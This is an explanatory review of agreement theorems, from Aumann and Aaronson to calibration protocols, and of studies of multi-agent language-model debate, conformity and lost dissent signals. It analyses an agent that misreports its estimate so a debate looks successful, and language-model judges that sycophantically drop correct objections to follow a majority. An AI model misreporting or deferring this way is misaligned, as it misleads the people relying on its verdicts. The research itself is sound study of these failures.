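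Aaronson also constructed a case where exchanging exact estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages. Each message settles one disagreement and creates another, because it lets the listener interpret evidence that they couldn't before. In the same case, two messages with deliberately added noise are enough. The length of a debate between ideal reasoners may therefore depend more on how they communicate than on how much they disagree.

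All these results average over the situations that the shared prior allows. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the agents still expect to agree quickly, but the real situation may be one they considered almost impossible. In that case, the bound does not guarantee that they will agree quickly.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute for most real questions. Aaronson gives a method for imitating it. The running time doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and he says the method isn't practical.

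In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) require much less. They describe a doctor and a predictive model that see different evidence about a series of patients. The model has learned from more patients, but the doctor can observe things such as a reaction to touch. For each patient, the two take turns predicting a number between 0 and 1 until they are within ε of each other. They then learn the true outcome and move on to the next patient.

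The doctor and the model both have to satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, across all patients for whom the doctor said 0.3 and the model then predicted 0.6, the average outcome must be 0.6. The average outcome must match the prediction in this way for every round and every pair of numbers, and also when the doctor responds to the model. Since exact numbers rarely repeat, the formal version groups the other party's predictions into narrow ranges and allows small errors.

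This is enough to make disagreement productive. If the average outcome y in such a group is v, then replacing an earlier prediction u with v changes the average squared error by

mean[(u − y)²] − mean[(v − y)²] = (v − u)²

For the patients above, moving the prediction from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the average squared error by 0.09. Squared error can't fall below zero, so large gaps can occur only a limited number of times. The argument has the same structure as Aaronson's, but the averages are over actual patients instead of an assumed prior. The improvement is also measured against real outcomes, while Aaronson asks only whether the agents agree with each other.

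With enough patients, the doctor's and the model's predictions come within ε of each other after at most 2/(δε²) rounds for all but a fraction δ of patients. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 2,000 rounds. As long as at least a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each extra round is also guaranteed to lower the average squared error.

The number of patients needed grows with 1/(ε⁶δ³), so for the same values it is some constant times a billion. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how little the parties need to assume than for estimating how long agreement would take in practice. If they recommend actions, such as treatments, instead of predicting numbers, the limit on rounds falls to about 1/(δε), or 100 here.

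Calibration is a weaker requirement than Bayesian reasoning because predictions only have to be right on average given the last two numbers, not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues show that a Bayesian with a correct prior will almost certainly be calibrated over enough conversations, however the other party behaves. They also show how to convert any existing model into a calibrated one by keeping its first prediction, then running a separate correction algorithm for each round and each range of the other party's last prediction.

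Collina and colleagues think the framework could help explain why language models reach consensus in debates, but they haven't applied it to these models. The main obstacle is probably that their correction algorithm receives the true outcome after every conversation, while a debate system in everyday use may never receive it.

### The same total without the updating

For ideal reasoners, the expected squared error of an estimate is E[X²] − E[eₜ²], so the error falls by as much as E[eₜ²] rises. The total squared gap therefore equals the total reduction in error from the first announcement to the last. Disagreement is limited because the agents can't remove more error than the first estimate contained.

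Capping cumulative disagreement can produce the same total without any of the improvement. Suppose a designer caps the sum of squared gaps at 0.25, and two agents keep repeating 0.4 and 0.6. Each gap adds 0.04, so the seventh pushes the total past the cap, even though neither agent has learned anything. Agents can also agree without reasoning. As Aaronson points out, two agents who ignore all their evidence and both answer 1/3 agree before they exchange a message.

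The bound of 1/4 would therefore work better as a diagnostic than as a cap. If the average total over many debates exceeds 1/4, the agents can't all be honest Bayesians with a common, correct prior. A lower average doesn't show that they are, because agents that conform to one another also have low totals. The comparison only works for squared gaps between probability estimates, so it doesn't apply to the budget of 2 in the earlier examples, which was based on answer disagreement.

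#### Agents with different priors

Suppose Alice approaches a coin as if she had seen eight heads and two tails, and Bob as if he had seen the reverse. Neither has any private evidence, and both know this. Alice estimates the probability of heads at 0.8, and Bob estimates it at 0.2. The squared gap is 0.36, so a single exchange already exceeds the bound. Repeating the estimates won't bring them closer, because each knows the difference comes from their priors.

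New evidence brings them closer. After ten shared tosses with five heads, Alice is at 0.65 and Bob at 0.35. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, they are at 0.53 and 0.47. A cap of 0.25 would have stopped them after the first exchange, even though they needed more tosses.

Theorists disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. John Harsanyi, a game theorist, argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann notes that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. But he adds that they may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, which could explain the disagreement instead.

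Aaronson considers an argument for a common prior. It traces every difference between two people's priors to an earlier influence, such as a teacher, before which their priors would have been the same. If the difference goes back to their genes, it is hard to see why either should trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed. Aaronson still rejects the common prior, because nothing in physics or biology predicts one and attempts to define it mathematically depend on arbitrary choices, such as which programming language to use when measuring how simple a hypothesis is. He doesn't conclude that every prior is equally rational.

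Debate designers can avoid some of this dispute because they choose the agents' starting points. Two copies of one model with the same prompt may nearly share a prior, but they also share the same evidence, so they have little new information to exchange. Giving them different personas may be more like giving them different priors, and then the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement.

#### An agent that misreports

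The posteriors in Aumann's theorem become common knowledge only if the two people tell each other their estimates and trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss the coin of unknown bias once, and both get heads. Alice announces 2/3. Bob now knows about two heads, so his honest estimate is 3/4, but he announces 1/2, as if he had seen tails. Alice believes him and moves to 1/2.

Alice and Bob agree after one gap of 1/6, which adds only 0.03 to the total squared gap. Bob still holds an estimate of 3/4, and Alice is now further from it than when she started, although an observer sees a short and successful conversation. If Alice had known that Bob always says 1/2, she would have ignored him and stayed at 2/3. Her justified distrust would then have kept the gap open until a disagreement budget ran out.

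This kind of lie is easier to catch in repeated conversations with feedback than in a single debate, which provides no record of predictions and outcomes. If Bob often says 1/2 when the outcomes average 3/4, anyone who compares his predictions with the outcomes can see that they aren't calibrated.

### Agreement is not the same as pooled evidence

Even honest Bayesians with a common prior can agree on a poor estimate. Suppose Alice sees one of two fair coins after they are tossed, Bob sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Whatever either of them sees, that chance is 1/2, so both announce 1/2. Their estimates are common knowledge and agree exactly, but if they had pooled their evidence, they would have known the answer for certain.

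Further rounds of estimates wouldn't help, because neither number contains any information about the coins. Saying "mine is heads" would settle the question immediately. This is a good reason for agents to exchange evidence along with their answers, and it shows a drawback of stopping as soon as the answers match.

The coins are an extreme case because each is useless alone, but together they are decisive. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) covers the opposite case, where, roughly speaking, each person's evidence becomes less valuable once the other's is known. A formal version of this condition, called rectangle substitutes, ensures that agents who agree closely enough are also close to the pooled estimate. The theorem guarantees an accuracy of ε when agents use Aaronson's short-message procedure with an agreement tolerance of ε³/1000, which is one millionth when ε is 0.1.

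Agents can also agree on an action that is much worse than the best they could achieve together. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they think is best until they agree. The value of the agreed action can decline exponentially as the task requires more communication, and the conversation can become arbitrarily long on tasks where a brief exchange of the right information would be enough. The paper shows that the conditions behind earlier guarantees, including rectangle substitutes, hold only in tasks that need very little communication.

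Calibration doesn't ensure that the parties pool their evidence either. If the model's first prediction is calibrated and the doctor repeats it, the doctor's predictions are calibrated too. The two parties agree immediately and satisfy the condition for fast agreement, but the model never gets the doctor's information about how the patient reacted to touch.

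## How disagreement disappears in language-model debates

Debates between language models also tend to end in agreement, often after a single exchange, so a cap on disagreement may have little effect. Ideal reasoners agree because they learn from each other's evidence, but language models may agree for other reasons, such as a tendency to follow the majority.

### How quickly agents agree

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates of up to twelve rounds between three copies of a small open-weight model. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In a control condition, reflection, each agent reconsidered its answer just as often but never saw the others' responses. On questions where the agents began divided, about 94–99% of panels were unanimous by round twelve of debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. Most of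 the agreement therefore came from reading the other agents' responses rather than from extra thinking.

Much of the disagreement can disappear at the first exchange, as it did in Shu's panels. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), four agents with different investment strategies proposed portfolios and revised them over five rounds. Their cash allocations ranged from 10% to 50% at the start and from 55% to 61% at the end. Every agent finished with more cash than any had first proposed, so they weren't simply averaging their views.

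A controller in this system adjusted the prompts to make the agents more or less agreeable. But the portfolios became more alike mainly at the first revision, before the controller could react. Even strong instructions against converging made little difference, though shorter debates preserved more variety.

A cumulative budget would rarely run out in debates like these. If three agents start with a two-to-one split and agree after one exchange, they use only a third of a budget of 2.

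Some panels stay divided. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave teams of ten agents arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers. When the agents were copies of Ministral 3 8B, the share supporting the most common answer fell from 55.2% when they worked alone to 42.3% after debate. Reading other agents' work seems to have confused this model. A budget would interrupt such a debate only after it had already done harm.

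### Why debate alone may not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why agents could agree without becoming more accurate. It models an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

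Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of them answer correctly, everyone's weights become 7 and 3, and belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If only one does, the weights become 4 and 6, and belief falls to 40%. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which gives weights of 6 and 4, or 60% again. In general, if an agent has belief p and total weight S, and reads n answers from agents with the same belief, its expected new belief is

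(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale. It rises in some debates and falls in others, but the average across debates stays the same. The same thing happens in Pólya's urn, a classic problem in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour.

The estimates of Aaronson's ideal reasoners also form a martingale, but they still improve, because his average is taken over every situation the prior allows. Suppose an ideal reasoner thinks A and B are equally likely and gets a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, its probability for A stays at 50%. But its probability for the true answer rises to 70% if the clue is right and falls to 30% if the clue is misleading, for an average of 58%. In Choi and colleagues' model, even the average belief in the true answer stays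 flat, because the agents only count answers and can't tell which ones have better support.

Voting does improve accuracy. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. In the example above, a vote held after one round of debate is right only 67% of the time. The agents are still right 60% of the time on average, but debate has shifted all their beliefs in the same direction, by chance toward or away from the right answer, so a vote corrects slightly fewer errors.

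Choi and colleagues also prove a result like Condorcet's for questions with several options, where the right answer only has to be the one each agent is most likely to choose. But the guarantee may require a very large panel. With four options and a ten-percentage-point lead for the right answer, it only applies to panels of more than 400 agents.

Their experiments used five agents on seven datasets, including maths, medicine, logic and common sense. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

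| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and two-round debate comes entirely from basic arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six datasets, both averaged about 73%. The two methods also differed little for a larger Qwen model and for GPT-4.

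The agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most datasets, as the martingale model predicts. But on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell steadily from 49.4% in round one to 40.5% in round five. A martingale doesn't explain a steady fall, so on this task the wrong answers may have been more persuasive than the right ones.

### Which assumptions the result depends on

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, which read only their two neighbours, may not. If only one of four agents in a ring answers correctly at first, the agent opposite it sees no correct answer and ends up with a lower belief in the correct answer than the others. Its belief should later rise towards its neighbours' beliefs, but theirs should fall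 by the same total amount, so the panel's average still doesn't change.

It matters much more that the model treats right and wrong answers as equally persuasive. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of giving correct answers an advantage. They froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%, well above the accuracy of voting. A system can't do this without already knowing the answers, but the result shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers.

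Two other rules needed no answer key. Under one, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answer. Under the other, each agent had a 30% chance of copying the majority answer. These rules raised accuracy after five rounds to 75.2% and 75.8%. Both encourage conformity, but they improved on ordinary debate because the majority was usually right on these datasets. Neither did better than voting at the start.

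Several later papers change the model so that right answers have an advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) considers giving more weight to confident agents. If right answers counted 1.5 times as much as wrong ones in the five-agent example, average belief in the right answer would rise from 60% to about 65% in one round. Weighting by confidence works only if confident agents are more often right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in all three of their models, and debate made confidence even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

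The same paper proves that starting with more varied answers can help without changing how beliefs move during the debate. Variety raises the initial chance of success, and the average then stays at that higher level. A designer could get this benefit by sampling more varied answers and voting on them.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), one agent leads and the others only criticise its work. The theorem doesn't apply because the leader doesn't average everyone's beliefs. The leader might still accept bad criticism, so the proof that its accuracy improves on average needs further assumptions.

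The theorem also covers only questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such set and that a judge scores its quality on a continuous scale. Debate could therefore improve a story on average without contradicting the theorem, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

### Rewarding agents that foresee the majority's mistake

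Voting works badly when most agents make the same mistake. In *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to identify a correct dissenter when this happens. They assume that agents that share a misconception expect everyone to agree with them, while an agent that recognizes the misconception can predict the others' error. In one of their examples, agents must make a humorous edit to the name "the jam". Most choose "the ham", while the dissenter chooses "the jar" and expects the others to get it wrong.

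In their system, AceMAD, each agent privately states its own probabilities and predicts the average probabilities of the other agents. The system scores the prediction q against the true average Q:

S = 1 − Σ [q(y) − Q(y)]²

with the sum running over the possible answers y. It then multiplies the agent's influence by exp(ηS), where η sets how fast influence changes, and repeats this every round.

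For example, suppose four of five agents give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and expect the others to do the same. The fifth gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and correctly predicts the others' beliefs, so it scores 1. Each agent in the majority predicts 0.9 for the wrong answer, but the other four agents average 0.7, so it scores 0.92. With η = 1, the dissenter's influence grows by about 8% per round relative to each of the others, so it would take 18 rounds to outweigh all four combined, compared with four rounds if η = 5.

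Liu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if the correct dissenter understands the majority's error and η is small enough. But if the dissenter is wrong and correctly predicts that its view is unpopular, while the other four are right and predict unanimity, the same calculation gives the dissenter the highest score. The method therefore works only if correct agents predict their peers better than mistaken agents do, which may not hold for ordinary questions.

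AceMAD was tested on questions that a single agent consistently failed, where a dissenter is more likely to be right. It improved on standard debate by 20.3%, and removing the predictions lowered performance by 14.6%. A test on all the questions in each dataset would show whether the method also overturns correct majorities.

### What makes an agent change its answer

Estornell and Liu found that when most agents give the same answer, the rest tend to adopt it, whether or not it is right. Similar models are especially vulnerable because they tend to make the same mistakes, so the answers they receive from other agents often repeat their own errors.

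Suppose an agent treats each copy of an answer as separate evidence that doubles the odds that the answer is correct. Four copies multiply the odds by 16. If all four come from the same flaw in the same model, they provide roughly as much evidence as one copy, so the odds should only double. Repeating the answer in later rounds makes the error worse.

To test when agents decide on an answer, Batra and colleagues forced them to answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, the forced answer already matched the final one in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. Under reflection, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. Agents may therefore often decide to change their answer before they write their explanation, which would make transcripts a poor guide to whether an argument was persuasive.

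An early decision doesn't prove conformity, since an agent might recognise a good argument as it reads. To separate conformity from persuasion, Batra and colleagues showed agents either the other agents' answers or their reasoning, but not both. For Qwen, the answers alone multiplied the odds of the other agent's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, while the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. Agents therefore respond to more than how many others agree, although a persuasive argument can still be wrong.

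Agents also respond to labels that have nothing to do with the argument. In another test, the prompt described the other agent as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of the other agent's answer:

| Change in the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
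| Member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Another agent's text to the agent's own earlier text | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The prompt described the source as having a good record, which would be a reason to trust it, but included no evidence of that record. The last row comes from a separate test in which agents gave identical text more weight when the prompt presented it as their own. This works against conformity by making agents slower to give up an earlier answer.

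Some answer changes have nothing to do with other agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found that agents changed many answers even when they reconsidered alone. It divides changes into self-revision, instability and conformity.

### More agreement, little more accuracy

Batra and colleagues also compared debate with voting and reflection. They used 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety, and measured accuracy on those with a reference answer and a fixed set of options. They kept only questions where a program could read every agent's answer. Wrong unanimity means all three agents give the same incorrect answer.

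| Model | Accuracy, debate minus initial vote | Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain in accuracy from debate was too small to distinguish from zero. Its gain was larger when debate was compared with reflection, because reconsidering alone made Llama less accurate. Debate therefore helped a little, but also made the agents more likely to be wrong together.

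When a panel began with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, the final answer matched the initial majority's in 73–83% of cases. A vote before the debate would have produced the same answer in those cases. In the other cases, debate changed the result, but the net gain was small.

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

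3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. The result is 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debating agents were worth 1.02–1.07 voters, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90–0.97. Under reflection, they were worth 1.70–2.10. Agreement after a long debate is thus little better evidence than one agent's answer, and someone checking the result loses a useful warning sign.

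Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate did worse than having agents work alone. Their ten agents answered, revised twice and then voted. In one control condition, agents saw only their own earlier answer. In another, they saw reasoning from unrelated problems, which tests whether a longer prompt has an effect of its own. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Dataset and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
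|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

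Revising alone beat debate in every row, though the differences for Llama aren't statistically significant. Debate also used 2.2–3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read nine others' responses. On hard arithmetic, Qwen agents did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the problem they were solving, though the unrelated solutions may still have contained useful methods.

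Debate hurt the models in different ways. Ministral agents that had the right answer on hard arithmetic abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. Qwen agents abandoned a right answer only 6.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18.8% of the time, but they still scored lower with debate than when they revised their answers alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote for settling on wrong answers. Another possible reason is that agents working alone corrected even more errors.

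Agents adopted the previous round's most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, but the figure includes cases where the most common answer was right. Having each agent read fewer of the other agents' responses saves computation, but it reduced conformity only slightly. On hard arithmetic, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 73.4% of the time after reading responses from nine other agents and 69.4% after reading responses from only two.

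### Stronger, weaker and mixed teams

These studies mostly used copies of one model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, then debated for two rounds. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds and compared the final vote with a vote on the first answers.

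Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams on common-sense questions, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On exam questions from many subjects, seven teams got worse and three improved. On school maths, six improved and four got worse. Many of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the losses on common-sense questions are consistent. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers after reading another agent's reasoning, and accepted flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

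Four of the teams illustrate how much the result depends on who is debating and on the comparison:

| Team | Dataset | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, two Mistral | Exam questions | 40.0% | 28.0% | 55.6% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | Exam questions | 65.8% | 58.8% | 82.6% |
| One of each model | Exam questions | 57.8% | 63.4% | 82.6% |
| One GPT, two Llama | School maths | 88.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |

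In the last two teams, the strongest model did at least as well by itself, though the weaker agents may have learned from it, which would be a good reason to agree. In the first two teams, debate moved the group further from its best member. Estornell and Liu's theoretical result suggests that a mix of abilities should help debate, but Wynn and colleagues' experiments show that in practice it often doesn't.

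Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, used larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one had the right answer, and measured the share that did not end with all agents agreeing on that answer. They call this the disagreement collapse rate, which is slightly misleading because the rate includes debates that stayed divided.

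| Team | Dataset | Best single agent | Debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Three Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% |
| Two Llama | Common sense | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Three Llama | Common sense | 85.0% | 84.5% | 49.4% |

On MMLU-Pro, three-agent teams with a Qwen majority gained about six points over a single agent. Two-agent teams gained almost nothing, which suggests that part of the benefit came from majority voting. The comparison didn't include teams that voted without debating, so it can't separate the effect of voting from the effect of debate.

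Yao and colleagues also used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable. Debates between equals worked worst when every agent was highly agreeable, and best when the team combined agreeable and independent agents. Some willingness to give way is useful because it lets an agent accept a correction.

*The Value of Variance* proposes detecting these failures by measuring uncertainty within each agent, between agents and in the system's final output, and reports that these measures reliably signal failure. Comparing agents can't reveal a wrong answer that they all share, so the measure within each agent would matter most when a panel is confident and unanimous.

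### When debate helps

Studies of debate conflict partly because they compare it with different baselines. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents scored 58.8% on hard arithmetic after debating, which was 33 percentage points higher than a single answer from one agent but two points lower than ten agents that revised their answers alone and then voted.

How a program reads answers can also change whether voting or debate scores higher. When Choi and colleagues required a fixed answer format on school maths, Qwen scored 94.0% with voting and 88.7% with debate. When they used Du and colleagues' method for reading answers, it scored 67.0% with voting and 75.3% with debate. That method misread many correct first answers, so some early gains from debate may have come from clearer formatting in later rounds.

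The choice of questions also affects how debate compares with voting. On questions that a single agent consistently failed, Liu and colleagues found that five-agent debate averaged 22.1% across six datasets and voting averaged 14.0%. Debate's advantage was almost 16 points on school science but about one point or less on logic and on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that debate is essential for hard questions.

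That conclusion is too strong, because selecting questions this way biases the comparison against voting. If an agent has already failed a question repeatedly, a vote among copies of it will probably fail too, while almost any procedure that makes agents change their answers could help. On a full dataset, the same changes would also overturn correct answers. A control in which each agent reconsidered its answer alone would have shown how much of the gain came from the debate itself.

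Debate is more likely to help when agents can check a proposed answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports large gains on logic puzzles, where an agent can test a proposed solution against each clue. This gives right answers an advantage that Choi and colleagues' model leaves out. Agents can't test answers to common-sense questions this way, which may be why all ten of Wynn and colleagues' teams got worse on them. Agents must also be able to do the check. Ministral's losses on arithmetic show that a verifiable answer isn't enough.

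Debate design may explain some of the remaining differences. In an error-detection task from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), two agents defend different answers and a judge decides. The agents' prompt instructs them to provide decisive tests and exact quotations and to accept valid points from the other side, and it penalises repetition.

When a judge decides the debate, as in Liang and colleagues' design, the judge can pick the right answer even if neither debater persuades the other. The martingale result covers agents that update by counting each other's answers, and most of the experiments on conformity used debates that end in a vote. Neither the result nor those experiments show how well a judge would choose between two opposing arguments.

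## What remaining disagreement is worth

If agents still disagree after a debate, the system can combine their answers, send the dispute to someone else, or keep them talking until they agree. The right choice depends on what the disagreement is good for. It can make a combined answer more accurate and show which answers need checking.

### How disagreement affects an average

When agents forecast a number or a probability, a simple identity links their disagreement to the accuracy of their average. It is called the ambiguity decomposition, and Krogh and Vedelsby introduced it in the 1990s for groups of neural networks. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. If agent i forecasts fᵢ, the average forecast is f̄ and the outcome is y, then

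(f̄ − y)² = mean[(fᵢ − y)²] − mean[(fᵢ − f̄)²]

To derive it, we write each agent's error as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), square it and average over the agents. The cross term vanishes because the agents' deviations from their average sum to zero.

Suppose three agents give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to an event that then happens, so y is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The average forecast is 0.6 and the spread is 0.06, so the error of the average is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. The table shows what happens if a designer makes the agents agree first:

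| Forecasts | Average individual error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| All 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| All 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| All 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Agreeing on 0.6 doesn't change the accuracy of the average, but it hides that one agent thought the event unlikely. Agreeing on 0.3 triples the error, and agreeing on 0.9 nearly removes it. If the event hadn't happened, 0.3 would have been the best of these values and 0.9 the worst. Whether agreement helps depends on where the agents converge, so a designer who pushes them to agree needs some reason to expect them to move towards the truth.

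More disagreement does not always help, even though the identity subtracts the spread, because spreading the forecasts out also raises the individual errors. If the agents forecast 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the spread grows to 0.11, the average individual error grows to 0.27, and the error of the average is still 0.16. Disagreement is useful when agents know different things, but random noise adds no knowledge and makes the average worse. If each of three agents adds independent noise with a variance of 0.03 to its forecast, then on average the individual errors rise by 0.03 and the spread rises by only 0.02, so the error of the average rises by 0.01.

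### Disagreement as a warning sign

A split vote can also signal that a panel's answer may be wrong. Shu measured how much of this signal remains after a debate. Seven judges, each a language model from a different provider, decided whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. Seven other models had written the code, and a full set of tests determined the right verdict. The judges first voted independently. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each.

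Before the debate, only 25% of the verdicts were unanimous, and 98 of the 600 were four-to-three splits. The panel was right on 65.3% of these close votes and on 85.5% of the rest. Rechecking only the close votes, about a sixth of the code, would therefore have found about a third of the panel's errors.

After one round of debate, this signal was almost gone. Nearly all the verdicts on the 291 pieces of code that Shu could track through every round were unanimous, and by the third round 99.3% were. The panel made 24 errors before the debate, 16 of them with at least one dissenter, and by the third round it made 22, all unanimous. In a smaller test on maths problems, unanimous errors rose from one to seven among 141 problems. Batra and colleagues also found that debate made unanimous errors more common.

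Losing those 16 dissents did little harm, because a single dissenter was only a weak sign of error. Most of the 291 pieces had a dissenter at the start, whether or not the panel was right. About 9% of the split verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of the unanimous ones. Close votes among the full 600 were much more informative.

The 291 pieces were also easier than average, because Shu dropped a piece of code whenever a program couldn't read one of the judges' verdicts. Of the pieces that dropped out in the first round of debate, 31.1% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%, so the collapse in disagreement doesn't depend on that model. But the experiment provides little evidence of how debate affects the most contested code, where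 a warning would be most useful.

#### Why the first answers are worth recording

The judges may have agreed because the arguments were good. To check, Shu repeated the first round of debate under other conditions and compared the results on 280 pieces of code:

| What each judge saw before voting again | Share of the rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other judges, only a request to look again | 79.6% |
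| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

Reconsidering alone raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, so most of the disagreement would have disappeared without a debate. Batra and colleagues' agents stayed much more divided when they did the same, which suggests that the effect depends on the models and the prompt.

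The other judges mainly influenced which way a judge switched. In the real debate, 96.3% of the judges' changes went towards the majority they had just seen, compared with 89.5% when the displayed verdicts were random. One judge correctly found a bug, then dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

A designer can preserve the signal from disagreement by saving each agent's answer and reasons before the agent reads the others' answers or reconsiders its own. This requires almost no extra computation, since the agents produce these answers anyway. The system can then use the first votes to decide what to check, even if debate later makes the panel unanimous.

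#### What an outside check can still change

Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel. A verifier ran each piece of code on a fixed 20% of the tests, and its verdict replaced one judge's vote. Replacing a vote changes the count by at most one, so it can change the result only when the panel splits four to three. The effect on accuracy is therefore

change in accuracy = P(close) × [P(fix | close) − P(break | close)]

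where P(close) is the share of close votes, "fix" means that the replacement corrects a wrong verdict, and "break" means that it spoils a right one. If debate removes every close vote, the effect is zero, however good the verifier is.

Each of the 291 pieces of code had seven votes that could be replaced, for a total of 2,037 possible replacements. Eight of these changed the panel's verdict before the debate, all of them corrections, and none did after any round of debate. But the eight corrections came from just two pieces of code, each counted once for every judge in its four-vote majority, so although the logic is sound, the measured loss is tiny. Across all 600 pieces, the verifier raised accuracy on the close votes by 5.8 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

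This limit applies only to a verifier with one vote. A verifier that can override the whole panel can change a unanimous verdict, but it needs a way to decide when to do so. Shu tried an override that acted only on close votes. It raised accuracy by 0.69 points when applied before the debate, but no close votes remained afterwards. An override without this restriction lowered accuracy by 0.34 points after the debate, because only one in three of its changes was right.

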